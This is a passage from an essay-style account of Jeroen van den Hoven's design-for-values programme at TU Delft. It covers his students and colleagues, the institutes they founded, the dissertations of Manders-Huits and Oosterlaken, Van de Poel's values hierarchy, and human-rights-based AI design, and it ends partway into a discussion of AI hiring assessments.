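# Jeroen van den Hoven's students and collaborators at Delft and their influence on AI ethics

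## Van den Hoven's programme at Delft, the people and the institutes

Jeroen van den Hoven is a Dutch philosopher and professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He argues that engineers should treat moral values such as privacy, fairness and safety as design requirements, alongside speed and cost, before they build anything. Philosophers and engineers at Delft have worked on this idea for roughly two decades, at first mostly in the ethics of information technology and later in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). They include his former doctoral students Noëmi Manders-Huits and Ilse Oosterlaken, the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Filippo Santoni de Sio, and the AI researcher Evgeni Aizenberg. Several research centres formed around this work and brought the idea to engineering students, Dutch government agencies and eventually the World Health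 Organization (WHO).

### Ethics at the design stage

Van den Hoven calls the proposal "frontloading ethics". In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, he writes that it rests on the assumption that people can impart values to the things they make and use. This conflicts with the familiar view that tools are neutral and that only their users do good or harm. A public building with stairs at every entrance, for example, keeps wheelchair users out even if the architect meant no harm and the staff are kind. Software can exclude people just as firmly, and the exclusion is much harder to see.

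Van den Hoven gives information technology special weight in his argument because he regards it as "constitutive", meaning that it partly makes up the activity to which people apply it. In a hospital that runs on electronic records, the software determines who can open a patient's file and what a doctor can order. Patient-centred care therefore remains an empty promise until it is part of that software's specifications and of the technical standards and protocols behind it. He also argues that makers should be able to demonstrate that a system has the moral properties they claim for it, and that governments should be able to compare rival architectures on those properties before they invest. Perhaps most important, in his view, users should be able to work with a system "while retaining their status as responsible human beings". He returned to this last demand years later in his work with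 Santoni de Sio on meaningful human control, the kind of control over an autonomous system that keeps people morally responsible for what it does.

To make moral values usable by engineers, Van den Hoven construes them as "non-functional requirements that can be decomposed and specified", as he puts it in his research statement for the UvA Institute for Advanced Study's *Jeroen van den Hoven* page. Non-functional requirements are the qualities a system must have while doing its job, such as reliability or security, as distinct from what it does, such as paying out a benefit. "Reliable" means little to a programmer until someone breaks it down into, say, a maximum number of minutes offline per month. Van den Hoven wants to specify privacy and fairness in the same way. It is much less obvious that fairness can be broken down like this without losing its meaning, and Van de Poel's values hierarchy,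 which links values to norms and norms to design requirements, is the group's best-known attempt to show how it could.

According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?*, technologies "embody and express" values and can also help or hinder people in realising them. Philosophers dispute whether an object can literally embody a value, but the practical case for frontloading doesn't depend on the answer. It requires only that technologies can help or hinder people in realising values, and that systems are harder to change once they are in use.

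A harder objection is that designers know least about a technology's effects when they can most easily change it, which philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. The institute's reply is its broad definition of design, which includes monitoring a solution and revising it during its lifetime. This is sensible, though the institute thereby concedes that addressing ethics at the start is not enough.

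### Value sensitive design and what Delft added

Van den Hoven's programme builds on value sensitive design, an American method for considering human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and colleagues began it in the 1990s, and van den Hoven used their name for it when he set out his own programme. According to Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD*, designers carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations iteratively, so a finding in one can reopen another.

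For example, a hospital may want a new records system. In the conceptual investigation, the designers work out who has a stake in the system and which values are involved. Doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders because they use the system. Patients are indirect stakeholders because it affects them, although they may never use it. The designers also have to decide what "privacy" means in this setting, whether secrecy, control over who reads a file, or something else. In the empirical investigation, they interview and observe the stakeholders, and may discover that nurses share passwords in emergencies because logging in takes too long. In the technical investigation, they examine which features of the system support or obstruct the values. A badge that logs a nurse in within a second might serve both speed and accountability. If no such feature exists, the designers return to the conceptual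 investigation to decide which value should give way.

Friedman's method also distinguishes between the values designers bring, the values a technology explicitly supports and the values stakeholders hold, so it has never simply equated good design with giving people what they ask for.

"Design for values" is Delft's umbrella term for methods that translate moral and social values into design requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute acknowledges its debt to Friedman and credits value sensitive design with making such work relatively well established in information technology. Delft added breadth, among other things, by applying the idea to architecture, water management, nuclear energy and military technology as well as to computing. The institute says that designers have established methods for safety and sustainability, but that work on responsibility and democracy has only just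 begun. Methods do not always transfer from one value to another. Life-cycle analysis, a standard tool in design for sustainability, may be useless for a value like responsibility. In the military domain, some of the people involved may try to undermine the value that a designer wants to secure.

The more philosophical addition is a distinction between social acceptance and moral acceptability. A product is socially accepted if the relevant stakeholders accept it, and morally acceptable if it respects all the relevant moral values. A product can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, most residents of a neighbourhood might welcome a camera system that singles out a minority, but their approval would not make it just. The institute's own example is that stakeholders may hold racist values, which designers should disregard. Designers must therefore listen to stakeholders and also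 ask which of their values can be justified.

This repairs a real weakness in any method that collects opinions and designs to fit them, but it also requires somebody to do the judging. The institute defines a moral value as one "whose promotion is supported by moral reasons", which leaves open whose reasons count and what happens when people's reasoning leads them to different answers. Requiring respect for *all* relevant moral values also helps little when privacy and safety conflict. Manders-Huits had already raised doubts of this kind about value sensitive design in 2010.

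### Five people and their ties to van den Hoven

Only two of the five were formally van den Hoven's students. In the Netherlands a doctoral candidate has one or more promotors, the professors who supervise and approve the dissertation. Manders-Huits, who defended hers on 25 June 2010 under the name Huits, had van den Hoven and Yao-Hua Tan as promotors and the philosopher Sabine Roeser as copromotor. Her dissertation, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (Huits 2010), is about the gap between a person's moral identity and the profile a database holds. In the acknowledgements she thanks van den Hoven for "coaching me all these years". The research was part of the Delft programme "Values in Engineering and Society", and the definition of value sensitive design she quotes in her introduction matches van den Hoven's abstract almost word for word.

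Oosterlaken defended her dissertation, *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design*, on 15 January 2013, with van den Hoven and Roeser as promotors and a grant from the Dutch research council, NWO. In it she asked what technology does to people's capabilities, meaning what they are realistically able to do or be. She had trained as an engineer in technology and society at Eindhoven before she took up philosophy. She and van den Hoven also co-edited a book on the capability approach, technology and design in 2012. She has since left academic research, according to TU Delft's *Ilse Oosterlaken* page, though she co-authored a 2022 publication with van den Hoven and Van de Poel.

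Van de Poel was van den Hoven's colleague, not his student, and edited, published and ran institutes alongside him. He took his doctorate at the University of Twente under Arie Rip and came to Delft in the late 1990s, where he worked under the philosopher Peter Kroes. He names Rip and Kroes as his models. In *Professor of Excellence is a philosopher in a science world*, an interview with the university's news outlet, Delta, he recalled finding "a handful of philosophers" there; now there are dozens. 4TU's *Ibo van de Poel* page describes him as "one of the architects" of design for values. He has also supervised more than thirty doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, so a good part of the approach's spread at Delft is due to him.

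Santoni de Sio earned his doctorate at Turin in 2008 and wrote on moral and legal philosophy, with no connection to technology, until he moved to Delft in 2012. He rose there from postdoctoral researcher to associate professor, and he published his best-known paper on human control with van den Hoven in 2018. He left in 2024 and is now a full professor at Eindhoven, according to TU Eindhoven's *Filippo Santoni de Sio* page.

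*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) sets out a method for building human rights into AI systems. At the time, Aizenberg worked on the computer science side of the university, in the Department of Intelligent Systems, and van den Hoven worked in the Department of Values, Technology and Innovation. Aizenberg, whose background includes signal processing, machine learning and biomedical imaging, led the human rights project as a postdoctoral researcher.

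"Delft school" is best treated as a convenient label for these people. The institutes' own term is a design "approach", and in Dutch architecture the Delft School is a traditionalist movement of the twentieth century. A school also suggests a master and a doctrine, but Van de Poel and Santoni de Sio had completed their philosophical training before they arrived, and Manders-Huits devoted part of her dissertation to asking whether the group's favourite method was good enough.

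### From a national centre to a design institute

Delft, Eindhoven and Twente, then the country's three technical universities, founded the first of the institutes, the 3TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, which became the 4TU centre when Wageningen joined. Van den Hoven was its founding scientific director from 2007 to 2013, according to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven* biography, and Van de Poel was managing director from 2006 to 2009. The directorship now rotates among the four universities. By 2022 the centre had a network of about eighty active researchers and a graduate school for doctoral candidates, according to the 4TU.Federation's *Marcel Verweij (WUR) new Scientific Director 4TU.Ethics* (2022).

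The centre's doctoral members publish their dissertations in 4TU.Ethics' *Simon Stevin Series in the Ethics of Technology*, whose catalogue gives a rough measure of growth. Manders-Huits's dissertation is volume 4 and Oosterlaken's is volume 8. The series had reached volume 46 by 2026, and seventeen of those volumes date from 2024 or later. Early titles deal with nuclear power, technological risk and engineering research. Recent ones include studies of machine learning and privacy, of humanoid robots, and of AI seen through the African philosophy of Ubuntu. These figures cover the field across four universities, so the growth is not all due to Van den Hoven.

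In 2015 van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and Van de Poel edited the *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design*, which Springer published. It covers the sources and theory of the approach, particular values, and fields of application, and includes a chapter by Oosterlaken on human capabilities. The handbook brought scattered work together under a common name, where newcomers could find it.

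The Delft Design for Values Institute followed in March 2017. A Delft researcher announced the opening that day in a blog post, TU Delft's *Joining Design for Values Institute* (2017), and listed four research themes: how to make values operational, how to assess them, how they change and how they conflict. Five of the university's eight faculties founded the institute:

- Architecture and the Built Environment
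- Civil Engineering and Geosciences
- Electrical Engineering, Mathematics and Computer Science
- Industrial Design Engineering
- Technology, Policy and Management

The Delft Design for Values Institute aims to lead the world in its subject and to spread the approach across disciplines. In the long term, it also wants every Delft engineer, researcher and student to be able to design for values and to account for the choices they make in the process. This last aim deserves the most attention because it would mean the method was no longer left to ethicists.

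Van den Hoven directed the institute through its first period. In December 2022, the university's executive board extended it for 2023 to 2027 and appointed Van de Poel as scientific director (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2022). The institute also began to choose annual themes, including Design for Justice for 2023 and Design for Human Autonomy for the academic year 2024–2025. The autonomy theme led to research workshops, a closing conference and a white paper. The institute also returned to Oosterlaken's subject, the capability approach, in *Designing for Values* (2025), a booklet that explains the approach to academics who design or teach design.

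In 2026, members of the Delft Design for Values Institute formed special interest groups on subjects including strategic autonomy and the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The programme for a symposium on AI in mental healthcare included a value sensitive design workshop about chatbots. Another project continued the exchange between Delft and value sensitive design by adding themes such as colonial history and global inequality to the Envisioning Cards, a toolkit from Friedman's method. For its research day on 1 December, the institute planned to introduce a second edition of the handbook and continue work on a common toolbox of methods, which its researchers were still assembling nearly ten years after the institute opened.

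### AiTech and the Digital Ethics Centre

Two further initiatives dealt directly with AI and digital technology. AiTech, active by 2020, was a multidisciplinary programme on meaningful human control over autonomous intelligent systems. Aizenberg, a machine-learning researcher, and van den Hoven, a moral philosopher, both belonged to it, which is how they came to write together. Its other work in 2020 included a paper on how to estimate people's values and norms with more confidence, a technical problem for any system meant to respect those values.

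In May 2022 TU Delft launched the Digital Ethics Centre on van den Hoven's initiative, and he became its scientific director. The centre continues his earlier programme. Its stated purpose is to translate ethical values into design requirements for engineers, policymakers and regulators. It works with outside partners on problems they face. One early partner was UWV, the Dutch agency for employee benefits, which wanted to collect and interpret data responsibly. Banks wanted to use AI to detect suspicious transactions without violating privacy or equality. In the launch announcement TU Delft also asked how to prevent the next *toeslagenaffaire*, the scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

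On 6 March 2025 the centre became a WHO Collaborating Centre on AI for health governance, the first of its kind. In this formal advisory role, it researches topics that WHO considers a priority, contributes to WHO guidance and runs training workshops. On 29 January 2026 it held an online workshop on AI and mental health with more than thirty experts. Their main concern was people, many of them young, who turn to generative AI for emotional support. The workshop's recommendations appear in WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026). The experts recommended that governments, health systems and industry treat such use as a public mental health concern, and that assessments of AI systems cover effects on mental health, including emotional dependence. They also recommended that developers design mental health support tools together with clinicians and people who have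 lived with mental illness.

The call for joint design is a clear example of frontloaded ethics, but the method is less suited to the worry behind the workshop. The chatbots in question are general-purpose tools that nobody designed or tested for mental health, so a team that had carefully consulted the stakeholders of the *intended* use could still have missed the people now most at risk. The experts therefore also asked for monitoring of long-term outcomes. Their recommendations do not bind WHO or its member states. WHO is meanwhile building a wider consortium of collaborating centres on AI for health, whose candidate members met at TU Delft from 17 to 19 March 2026 to agree on priorities.

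## Two dissertations that tested the programme, 2010 and 2013

Van den Hoven's programme assumes that designers can work out which values matter in a project and what each requires. Two of his doctoral students examined that assumption. Noëmi Manders-Huits began with the databases that governments and companies keep on people, and came to doubt that value sensitive design could tell designers which values to build in. Ilse Oosterlaken began with poverty and development, and brought in a theory of what technology should do for people. The philosopher Naomi Jacobs later used that theory to try to fix the faults Manders-Huits had found.

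### The person and the profile

Manders-Huits contrasts moral identity with practical identity. A practical identity is the set of facts by which an organisation recognises, sorts and serves someone, such as a name, a customer number, a postcode or a risk score. It has to stay fixed so that a bank, for example, can check that a caller is the person who opened the account. A moral identity also includes how a person sees her own life, what she is ashamed of and what she hopes to become. It changes over time, partly through her own actions.

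In an invented example from a chapter she wrote with van den Hoven, a single woman in her early thirties often lends her discount card to another shopper, who buys nappies with it. The supermarket's system classes the woman as a young mother, and she starts to receive advertisements for baby products. Then a bank's agent offers her a family savings account. This is only a nuisance, but it becomes harm, or even discrimination, when companies use the profile to decide what the woman may buy or which offers she sees.

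An accurate profile can also restrict a person, so correcting the error would not remove the concern. Manders-Huits imagines a woman whose test results give her a 56% chance of breast cancer at 35 and a 72% chance at 50. The woman may begin to think of herself as a future patient and hesitate to buy a house or plan a journey, even if she never develops the disease. The example draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that people shape themselves to the categories available to them. Manders-Huits does not measure how often profiles have this effect. She recommends that organisations record as little as possible, keep it no longer than necessary, and let people adjust and endorse their own profiles.

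### Four reasons to protect identity data

She and van den Hoven argued that data protection law covered too little. The 1995 European directive protected only information about an identified or identifiable person. But a detective or marketer can build a file on "the owner of a blue Mercedes" without knowing who that is, and one more detail may later link the whole file to a single person. They therefore proposed protecting all "identity-related information", including descriptions that do not yet single anyone out.

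They give four moral reasons for doing so. The first is to prevent harm. Thieves use such information to empty bank accounts and stalkers use it to find their victims, so restricting access to it reduces the danger, much as restricting access to firearms does. Another reason is to keep the market fair. A shopper who buys coffee with a loyalty card also hands over a record of the purchase that can be sold, often without knowing what it is worth or what she has agreed to.

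The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued for keeping social spheres separate because different goods have their own rules of distribution, so that money should not buy votes or a university degree. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven apply this to information. Patients who gladly let doctors use their medical records to cure disease still object when an employer or a mortgage lender uses them. On this account, it is wrong for the information to reach the employer or lender, even if it is true and nobody stole it.

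Their remaining reason is moral autonomy, a person's freedom to revise her identity without others defining it for her. They borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that everyone is owed "an effort at identification", an attempt to see the world, including the label others apply to that person, from her point of view. Because nobody can know another person as she knows herself, those who keep files should be modest about what they can learn from them, and should let people authorise and correct entries where appropriate.

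Engineers can turn harm prevention, fair trading and separate spheres into requirements fairly directly, with access controls, clear terms and limits on passing data along. Moral autonomy is harder, because a database cannot make an effort to understand anyone. A correction button would give the woman in the supermarket a useful way to object, but not what Williams had in mind. The two authors also want access to all identity-related information to depend on informed consent. This fits badly with their own wider definition of such information, because a file that describes only "the owner of a blue Mercedes" does not show whose consent to ask for.

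### Five objections to value sensitive design

Manders-Huits then asked whether value sensitive design could build such moral requirements into technology. Her running example is an online system that advises patients with aneurysms based on a questionnaire they fill in. The patients cannot see how the system arrived at its advice or what the alternatives are.

Designers first have to decide whom to consult. Manders-Huits finds no clear procedure for this in the method, and no account of how much input is enough. The patients and doctors who use the system are easy to identify, but it is less clear whether their families and insurers count as stakeholders. She concedes that all stakeholder analysis has this difficulty. It is more serious here because these designers aim to be fair, and overlooking someone is itself unfair. No method could guarantee a complete list, so it is reasonable to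 expect designers to explain whom they left out and why.

Manders-Huits also questions what interviews and surveys contribute to the conceptual work. Patients who fear for their autonomy may not understand the system well enough to judge. They may also mean different things by autonomy, since one may want to choose her own treatment while another only wants to know the reasons for the advice. In a 2002 study of web users by Friedman, Helen Nissenbaum and colleagues, 67% feared for their security and 49% for their privacy, but the researchers had not defined either word and acknowledged that conclusions were difficult to draw. Opinions also change with experience. Manders-Huits would rather have stakeholders deliberate than fill in a survey, so that they can question and revise their views.

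Even perfect knowledge of what people value would not show what is valuable. Friedman and her colleagues agree, and warn against deriving an "ought" from an "is". Manders-Huits replies that they do it anyway, because they make values depend on people's interests and desires and then treat stakeholders' values as the moral input to a design. The charge is only partly right, because designers commit no fallacy if they use interviews to find out what is at stake and then argue about which answers deserve weight. But the method gives them little help with that argument, and a team short of time will probably skip it. The Delft institute later distinguished social acceptance from moral acceptability, which identifies the missing step but does not explain how to carry it out.

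The notion of value is also vague. Friedman and Peter Kahn define autonomy as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them reach their goals, which Manders-Huits considers too general to guide a design. In UrbanSim, a project that simulates land use and transport, stakeholders choose indicators that reflect what matters to them, and she sees no way in the method to separate a moral value from a preference or a whim. Van de Poel suggested to her that each project might have to work out its own definitions. Friedman and Kahn reply more fully with a "middle position", in which some values are universal but play out differently in different cultures. Manders-Huits answers that this leaves the problem unsolved. People in one culture may take dignity as a reason to treat everyone equally, while people in another use it to assign women a lower place. Her answer is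 convincing, because anyone who holds the middle position needs a test for telling a local version of a value from a violation of it.

In practice the most pressing objection concerns conflicts between values. The aneurysm system might give better advice if it collected more personal data, but collecting less would protect privacy. Manders-Huits finds nothing in value sensitive design to settle whether the designers or a majority of stakeholders should decide how much of one to give up for the other, or on what principle. She concludes that the method needs an explicit ethical theory.

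### Value-conscious design and two failed attempts

She calls her alternative value-conscious design. It keeps the three investigations of value sensitive design and adds four demands. The designers should:

- state their moral aims and what they count as a value;
- name the ethical theory they are using;
- specify for each project whose values they will consider, how they will study them and how the findings will lead to decisions;
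- include a "values advocate" in the team, who explains the choice of stakeholders, brings conflicts into the open and questions decisions.

This would let others see and dispute the designers' moral reasoning. But Manders-Huits does not choose an ethical theory, and she accepts that different theories lead to different descriptions of the same situation. A utilitarian team and a Kantian team could both meet her demands and build different systems. Aizenberg and van den Hoven later tried to avoid this problem by taking their values from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

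By then Manders-Huits knew from experience that ethicists struggle to influence a design. *Values and Pragmatic Action* (2009), which she wrote with the American information scholar Michael Zimmer, describes how each of them joined or approached a technical project and achieved little. Zimmer worked with engineers on a system through which cars would warn one another of hazards. Each car would broadcast data ten times a second, potentially including its location, its speed and an identifier, so anyone who collected the messages could reconstruct where a driver had been. Some engineers thought encryption was enough, and others dismissed the threat. The engineers rejected some privacy protections, apparently because of cost and efficiency. Working groups cancelled planned privacy workshops, and staff changes and legal worries hampered Zimmer's work with the more sympathetic designers.

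Manders-Huits had a better start. A Dutch team that was designing a system for sharing user profiles between organisations invited her and other ethicists to join. The system would, for example, let a film rental company draw on a customer's record at an online bookshop. The ethicists attended design meetings and identified where the system could protect privacy, but struggled to turn their concerns into specifications the engineers could build. New managers then arrived who did not share the commitment to ethics, and they dropped the ethical work when the project needed to speed up.

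Manders-Huits and Zimmer note that the successful projects in their field came from academic laboratories, where the whole team already agreed that values mattered. Two cases, told by the people involved, cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere. In the Dutch case, the ethicists had trouble writing specifications, and a manager cut their work to save time. A better method might have helped with the specifications, as van den Hoven's programme promises, but no method or ethical theory would have stopped the manager.

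As a remedy, the two authors propose a values advocate, who should lead the team on moral questions by educating the others and pressing for particular choices. They consider an authoritarian advocate too heavy-handed and a mere adviser too passive. They expect the advocate to win acceptance through well-justified positions, which is optimistic given their own experience.

### Capabilities and conversion factors

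Oosterlaken started from an explicit view of what is good for people, taken from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In their theory, a functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well fed or travelling. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A person who fasts and a person who starves are both undernourished, but only the one who fasts could eat. Sen and Nussbaum want policy to expand capabilities and let people choose how to use them.

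Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether a resource gives its owner a capability. In Sen's example, a bicycle does little for an owner whose disability prevents her from riding it. Oosterlaken adds that a bicycle is more useful to its owner in the Netherlands than in the Sahara. Counting bicycles would miss these differences, and asking owners whether they are satisfied might miss them too, because people who have long gone without something often adjust their wishes to what seems possible. Sen calls these "adaptive preferences", and they are a strong reason not to accept stakeholders' stated values uncritically.

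In 2009 Oosterlaken proposed "capability sensitive design", by analogy with value sensitive design. Designers would ask what a product enables particular people to do or be, and account for the conversion factors that stand in their way. A hand-operated tricycle, for instance, can give some disabled people the mobility that a bicycle cannot. Oosterlaken also advises designers to alternate between "zooming in" on the details of a device and "zooming out" to the people, institutions and other technologies around it. For example, even a well-engineered electric car is of little use without somewhere to charge it.

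### Podcasts for cattle farmers in Zimbabwe

With David Grimshaw and Pim Janssen, Oosterlaken applied these ideas to a project in the Mbire district of Zimbabwe. In 2007 the development organisation Practical Action and a local partner introduced mp3 players loaded with spoken lessons on subjects such as cattle care, because advisory services for farmers had become unreliable. The district had no electricity, telephone network or FM radio, and about a quarter of its people could not read. Residents named the player *kamuchina kemombe*, "a machine with knowledge of cattle management".

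The players' spoken lessons in the local language suited people who could not read. After consulting residents, Practical Action added loudspeakers so that villagers could listen together under a tree. The office of Zimbabwe's president had made clear it would hold the organisation responsible for everything on the players, so Practical Action disabled the recording function before handing them to the community workers who would play the lessons.

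The device's usefulness also depended on circumstances around it. Someone had to take the batteries by car to an office with mains electricity. A lesson that recommended vaccination did not help a farmer who could not find or afford the vaccine. The same player also gave different people different capabilities. Men sat close to it and participated more actively in the discussion, while women sitting about ten metres away had trouble hearing. Some women needed their husbands' permission to visit the community worker and hear a lesson again. Some traditional healers lost clients.

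Practical Action's own evaluation reported fewer animal deaths and higher yields of milk and crops. The capability analysis also covers who gained and what the gains allowed them to do. One farmer, for example, could now pay his children's school fees. But Practical Action had not planned the project around capabilities, and Grimshaw had worked for the organisation. The case therefore supports the approach for examining a technology afterwards, but does not show whether designers who start from it build better technology.

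Oosterlaken and her co-authors also compared the players with two alternatives. An internet centre would in principle have offered villagers far more choice, but it would have been useless without electricity. Players with Bluetooth and a working recorder would have let villagers share their own knowledge, but at the risk of government interference. The players they received improved their livelihoods but gave them less control over the content. The researchers describe this as a tension between well-being and agency, a person's power to act on her own goals. They do not say which device would have been best.

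### Jacobs's proposal and the objections that survive

Sen has always refused to list the capabilities that matter, because he thinks the right list may depend on its purpose and the public should decide it. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires bringing every person above a threshold in each. Her version gives designers a definite list to work with. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), Jacobs combined it with value sensitive design, which lacked an ethical theory, and tested the result on an imagined therapy chatbot.

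Her proposal meets several of Manders-Huits's objections. The list states what is valuable independently of what stakeholders prefer, so designers no longer have to derive values from preferences. The theory settles which capabilities matter, and empirical research, including interviews, can then identify the conversion factors that determine whether particular users will have them. These advantages depend on accepting the list. Nussbaum developed it through long discussion with people around the world, but Sen's reasons for refusing to make one still apply, and a team that rejects it must again decide which theory to use.

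Conflicts between values remain the strongest objection. Nussbaum's threshold settles some of them, since designers may not push a few users below the minimum to make things more convenient for most. The threshold helps much less when two capabilities on her list are at stake. Suppose a therapy chatbot could alert a doctor whenever a user seemed suicidal. The alert might save that user's life, but knowing about it might stop others from confiding in the chatbot. Nussbaum's list includes both life and an emotional development free from crippling fear, and capability theorists regard such goods as incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Oosterlaken acknowledges that capability theorists have not agreed on how to rank or weigh capabilities.

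The problem of identifying stakeholders also remains, and Nussbaum's theory makes it harder. If every person must reach the threshold, designers need to know about everyone the technology affects, including the women at the back of the village meeting. Even then, designers control only some of the conditions that determine what those women can do.

The theory also doesn't give an ethicist any authority inside a company. Jacobs tried her framework on an imagined product, so the exercise could not show whether it would survive pressure from a manager with a deadline. The ethical work in the Dutch profiling project did not survive that kind of pressure.

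## From values to requirements for AI, 2013 to 2026

In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), Van de Poel set out a scheme for turning moral concerns into design specifications, a step that had troubled the ethicists on the Dutch profiling project. Aizenberg and van den Hoven later used the scheme to connect human rights with the design of AI systems. Van de Poel later studied what happens when a system keeps learning, or people's values change, after the designers have finished.

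### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel's values hierarchy has three levels, which a team may subdivide. Values are at the top and are the most general descriptions of what is good or desirable, such as privacy. Norms are in the middle and state what it means to respect a value in a particular setting. Design requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough for an engineer to implement.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven illustrate the scheme with privacy. In their example, the stakeholders in a system decide that privacy means that people consent to the processing of their data, that the data stay confidential and that people can erase them. The engineers turn consent into an explicit opt-in, so the system processes a person's data only after that person has agreed. They turn confidentiality into homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them, and erasure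 into a function that deletes a person's data. Each requirement may need more detail, such as whether deletion covers backup copies.

A team can also work upwards, asking of each item what it is "for the sake of". The answer takes one of four forms:

- The lower item is a means to the higher one, as encryption is to confidentiality.
- The lower item is a goal that contributes to the higher one, as confidentiality contributes to privacy.
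- The lower item enables the higher one without contributing to it directly. A page that lists who holds a person's data protects nothing, but it enables her to decide what to delete.
- The lower item removes an obstacle to the higher one. Cutting a forty-page privacy notice to one page removes an obstacle to informed consent.

Each step down the hierarchy is a judgement about a particular context, not a deduction. A person can care about privacy and still reject the opt-in without contradicting herself. She might argue that employees who fear for their jobs cannot freely refuse an employer's request, so consent hardly protects them. The hierarchy is mainly useful for putting such judgements on paper, where others can dispute them. Van de Poel suggested in a lecture that stakeholders could also draw up rival hierarchies to find out where they really disagree, according to the Delft Design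 for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018).

One of Van de Poel's examples in that lecture shows the limits of the scheme. A designer of hen housing starts from animal welfare, adopts the norm that a hen needs enough living space, and specifies at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, about three-quarters of an A4 sheet, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. An audience member asked whether someone who cared about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important, but his method does not cover it.

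An inspector can measure the 450 square centimetres with a ruler but has no instrument for checking whether they amount to welfare. Peter Kroes and Van de Poel discuss this problem in a chapter of the 2015 handbook, which the Delft Design for Values Institute summarises. Physicists can measure a quantity objectively because they have a network of well-tested theories and procedures. Designers have no such network for moral values, so they need further value judgements to decide what to measure. Kroes and Van de Poel do not think this makes the choice arbitrary, and they look to technical codes and standards for a reasonable consensus.

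A design team also has to choose a conception of each value before it writes norms. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, compares three conceptions of privacy for a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need an interface for deciding who sees what and changing those decisions later. If it means "contextual integrity", the idea that information should flow as people expect in the setting where they shared it, the designers must determine those expectations beforehand and regulate the data accordingly. The writer who reported on the 2018 lecture wanted to add a fourth level to the diagram for conceptions. The suggestion is good because a team that skips this step will probably adopt whichever conception is easiest to program.

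### When values conflict

The hierarchy does not remove the conflicts between values that Manders-Huits considered pressing. Suppose a team ranks three car designs, A, B and C, on three values. On safety the order is A, B, C; on sustainability, B, C, A; and on affordability, C, A, B. A beats B on two values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting values produces no winner. Van de Poel connects such conflicts to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which he takes to show that no procedure can combine scores on separate values into an overall score without violating at least one minimally reasonable condition.

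Designers can avoid the theorem's result by putting all values on a common scale, as cost-benefit analysis does, but then they must decide how much safety they would give up to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Van de Poel also describes ways to proceed without weighing values against each other. A team can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. It can also specify a value differently, so that the requirements no longer conflict, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. These methods may leave several acceptable designs, or none, and someone must still set the minimums.

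### Human rights at the top

Van de Poel leaves open which values belong at the top of a hierarchy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven fill that place from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives them a moral starting point without a full ethical theory. They treat the rights as moral values rather than as law, so stakeholders may ask for more than the law demands. Their hierarchy runs as follows:

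1. Human dignity is at the root.
2. Freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life serve dignity.
3. Privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and safety serve the values above them, and designers may add to this list.
4. Norms and design requirements follow, which designers settle with stakeholders for each system.

Some values serve more than one purpose. Privacy supports both freedom and equality, for example, while transparency supports freedom and solidarity.

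Dignity is too broad to guide a programmer, so the two authors work from three ways of violating it, which the philosopher Moshe Halbertal identified. A person may be humiliated, which includes losing control over how she presents herself. Others may treat her as an exchangeable means to their ends, or reject what she has to contribute.

All of this applies to software that scores job applicants from a recorded interview. An applicant who cannot find out why she scored badly is helpless in Halbertal's sense. The software also limits her freedom if an employer judges her by what people with similar data tend to do, instead of by what she has done and intends to do. Equality is at risk even if the designers remove sex and ethnicity from the data, because other details can stand in for them. Solidarity matters if the software compares a gap in her career with other people's records but ignores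 the illness that caused it.

A team that starts from transparency might reach the norm that applicants can contest a score, and then require an explanation that applicants can understand and a recruiter with the authority to change the result. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave such requirements to designers, who are meant to work them out with the people affected. They would do this through interviews, imagined scenarios and prototypes, over several rounds of the three investigations of value sensitive design. A complaints button is useless if nobody reads the complaints, so the requirements can concern the organisation as well as the software.

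They also ask which parts of an activity a machine should take over, using a technique that Santoni de Sio helped to develop. A university could use an algorithm to match courses to a student's grades and specialisation. A human adviser does this too, but she may also draw out interests the student had not considered and offer support when the student is anxious. A university that looked only at the activity's goal would miss these parts of the adviser's work.

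Designers using this method may sometimes have to reject AI altogether. If no proposed version of a system satisfies the important norms, they can first look for a new technical solution. If that fails, they can trace the unmet norms up the hierarchy to see which rights the system would violate, and reject it. The authors compare this with the certification standards that cars, aircraft and bridges must meet. Their rule fills the gap that the battery cage exposed, but someone needs the power to enforce it. The authors place the main responsibility on the organisation that introduces the system, and want the state to oversee the process and settle disputes. Without that oversight, an employer who had already paid for the software would decide whether to abandon it.

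### Job seekers and the teamwork score

Aizenberg continued the work on hiring with van den Hoven and the philosopher Matthew Dennis. In *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments* (2023), they argue that such assessments inherit four assumptions from psychological testing: a trait is stable across time and settings, each person has a true score for it, variation between measurements is error, and a number can represent the trait meaningfully. These assumptions are reasonable for lifting a given weight or running a given distance, but they fit teamwork and creativity badly, because what counts as good teamwork depends on the colleagues and the job.

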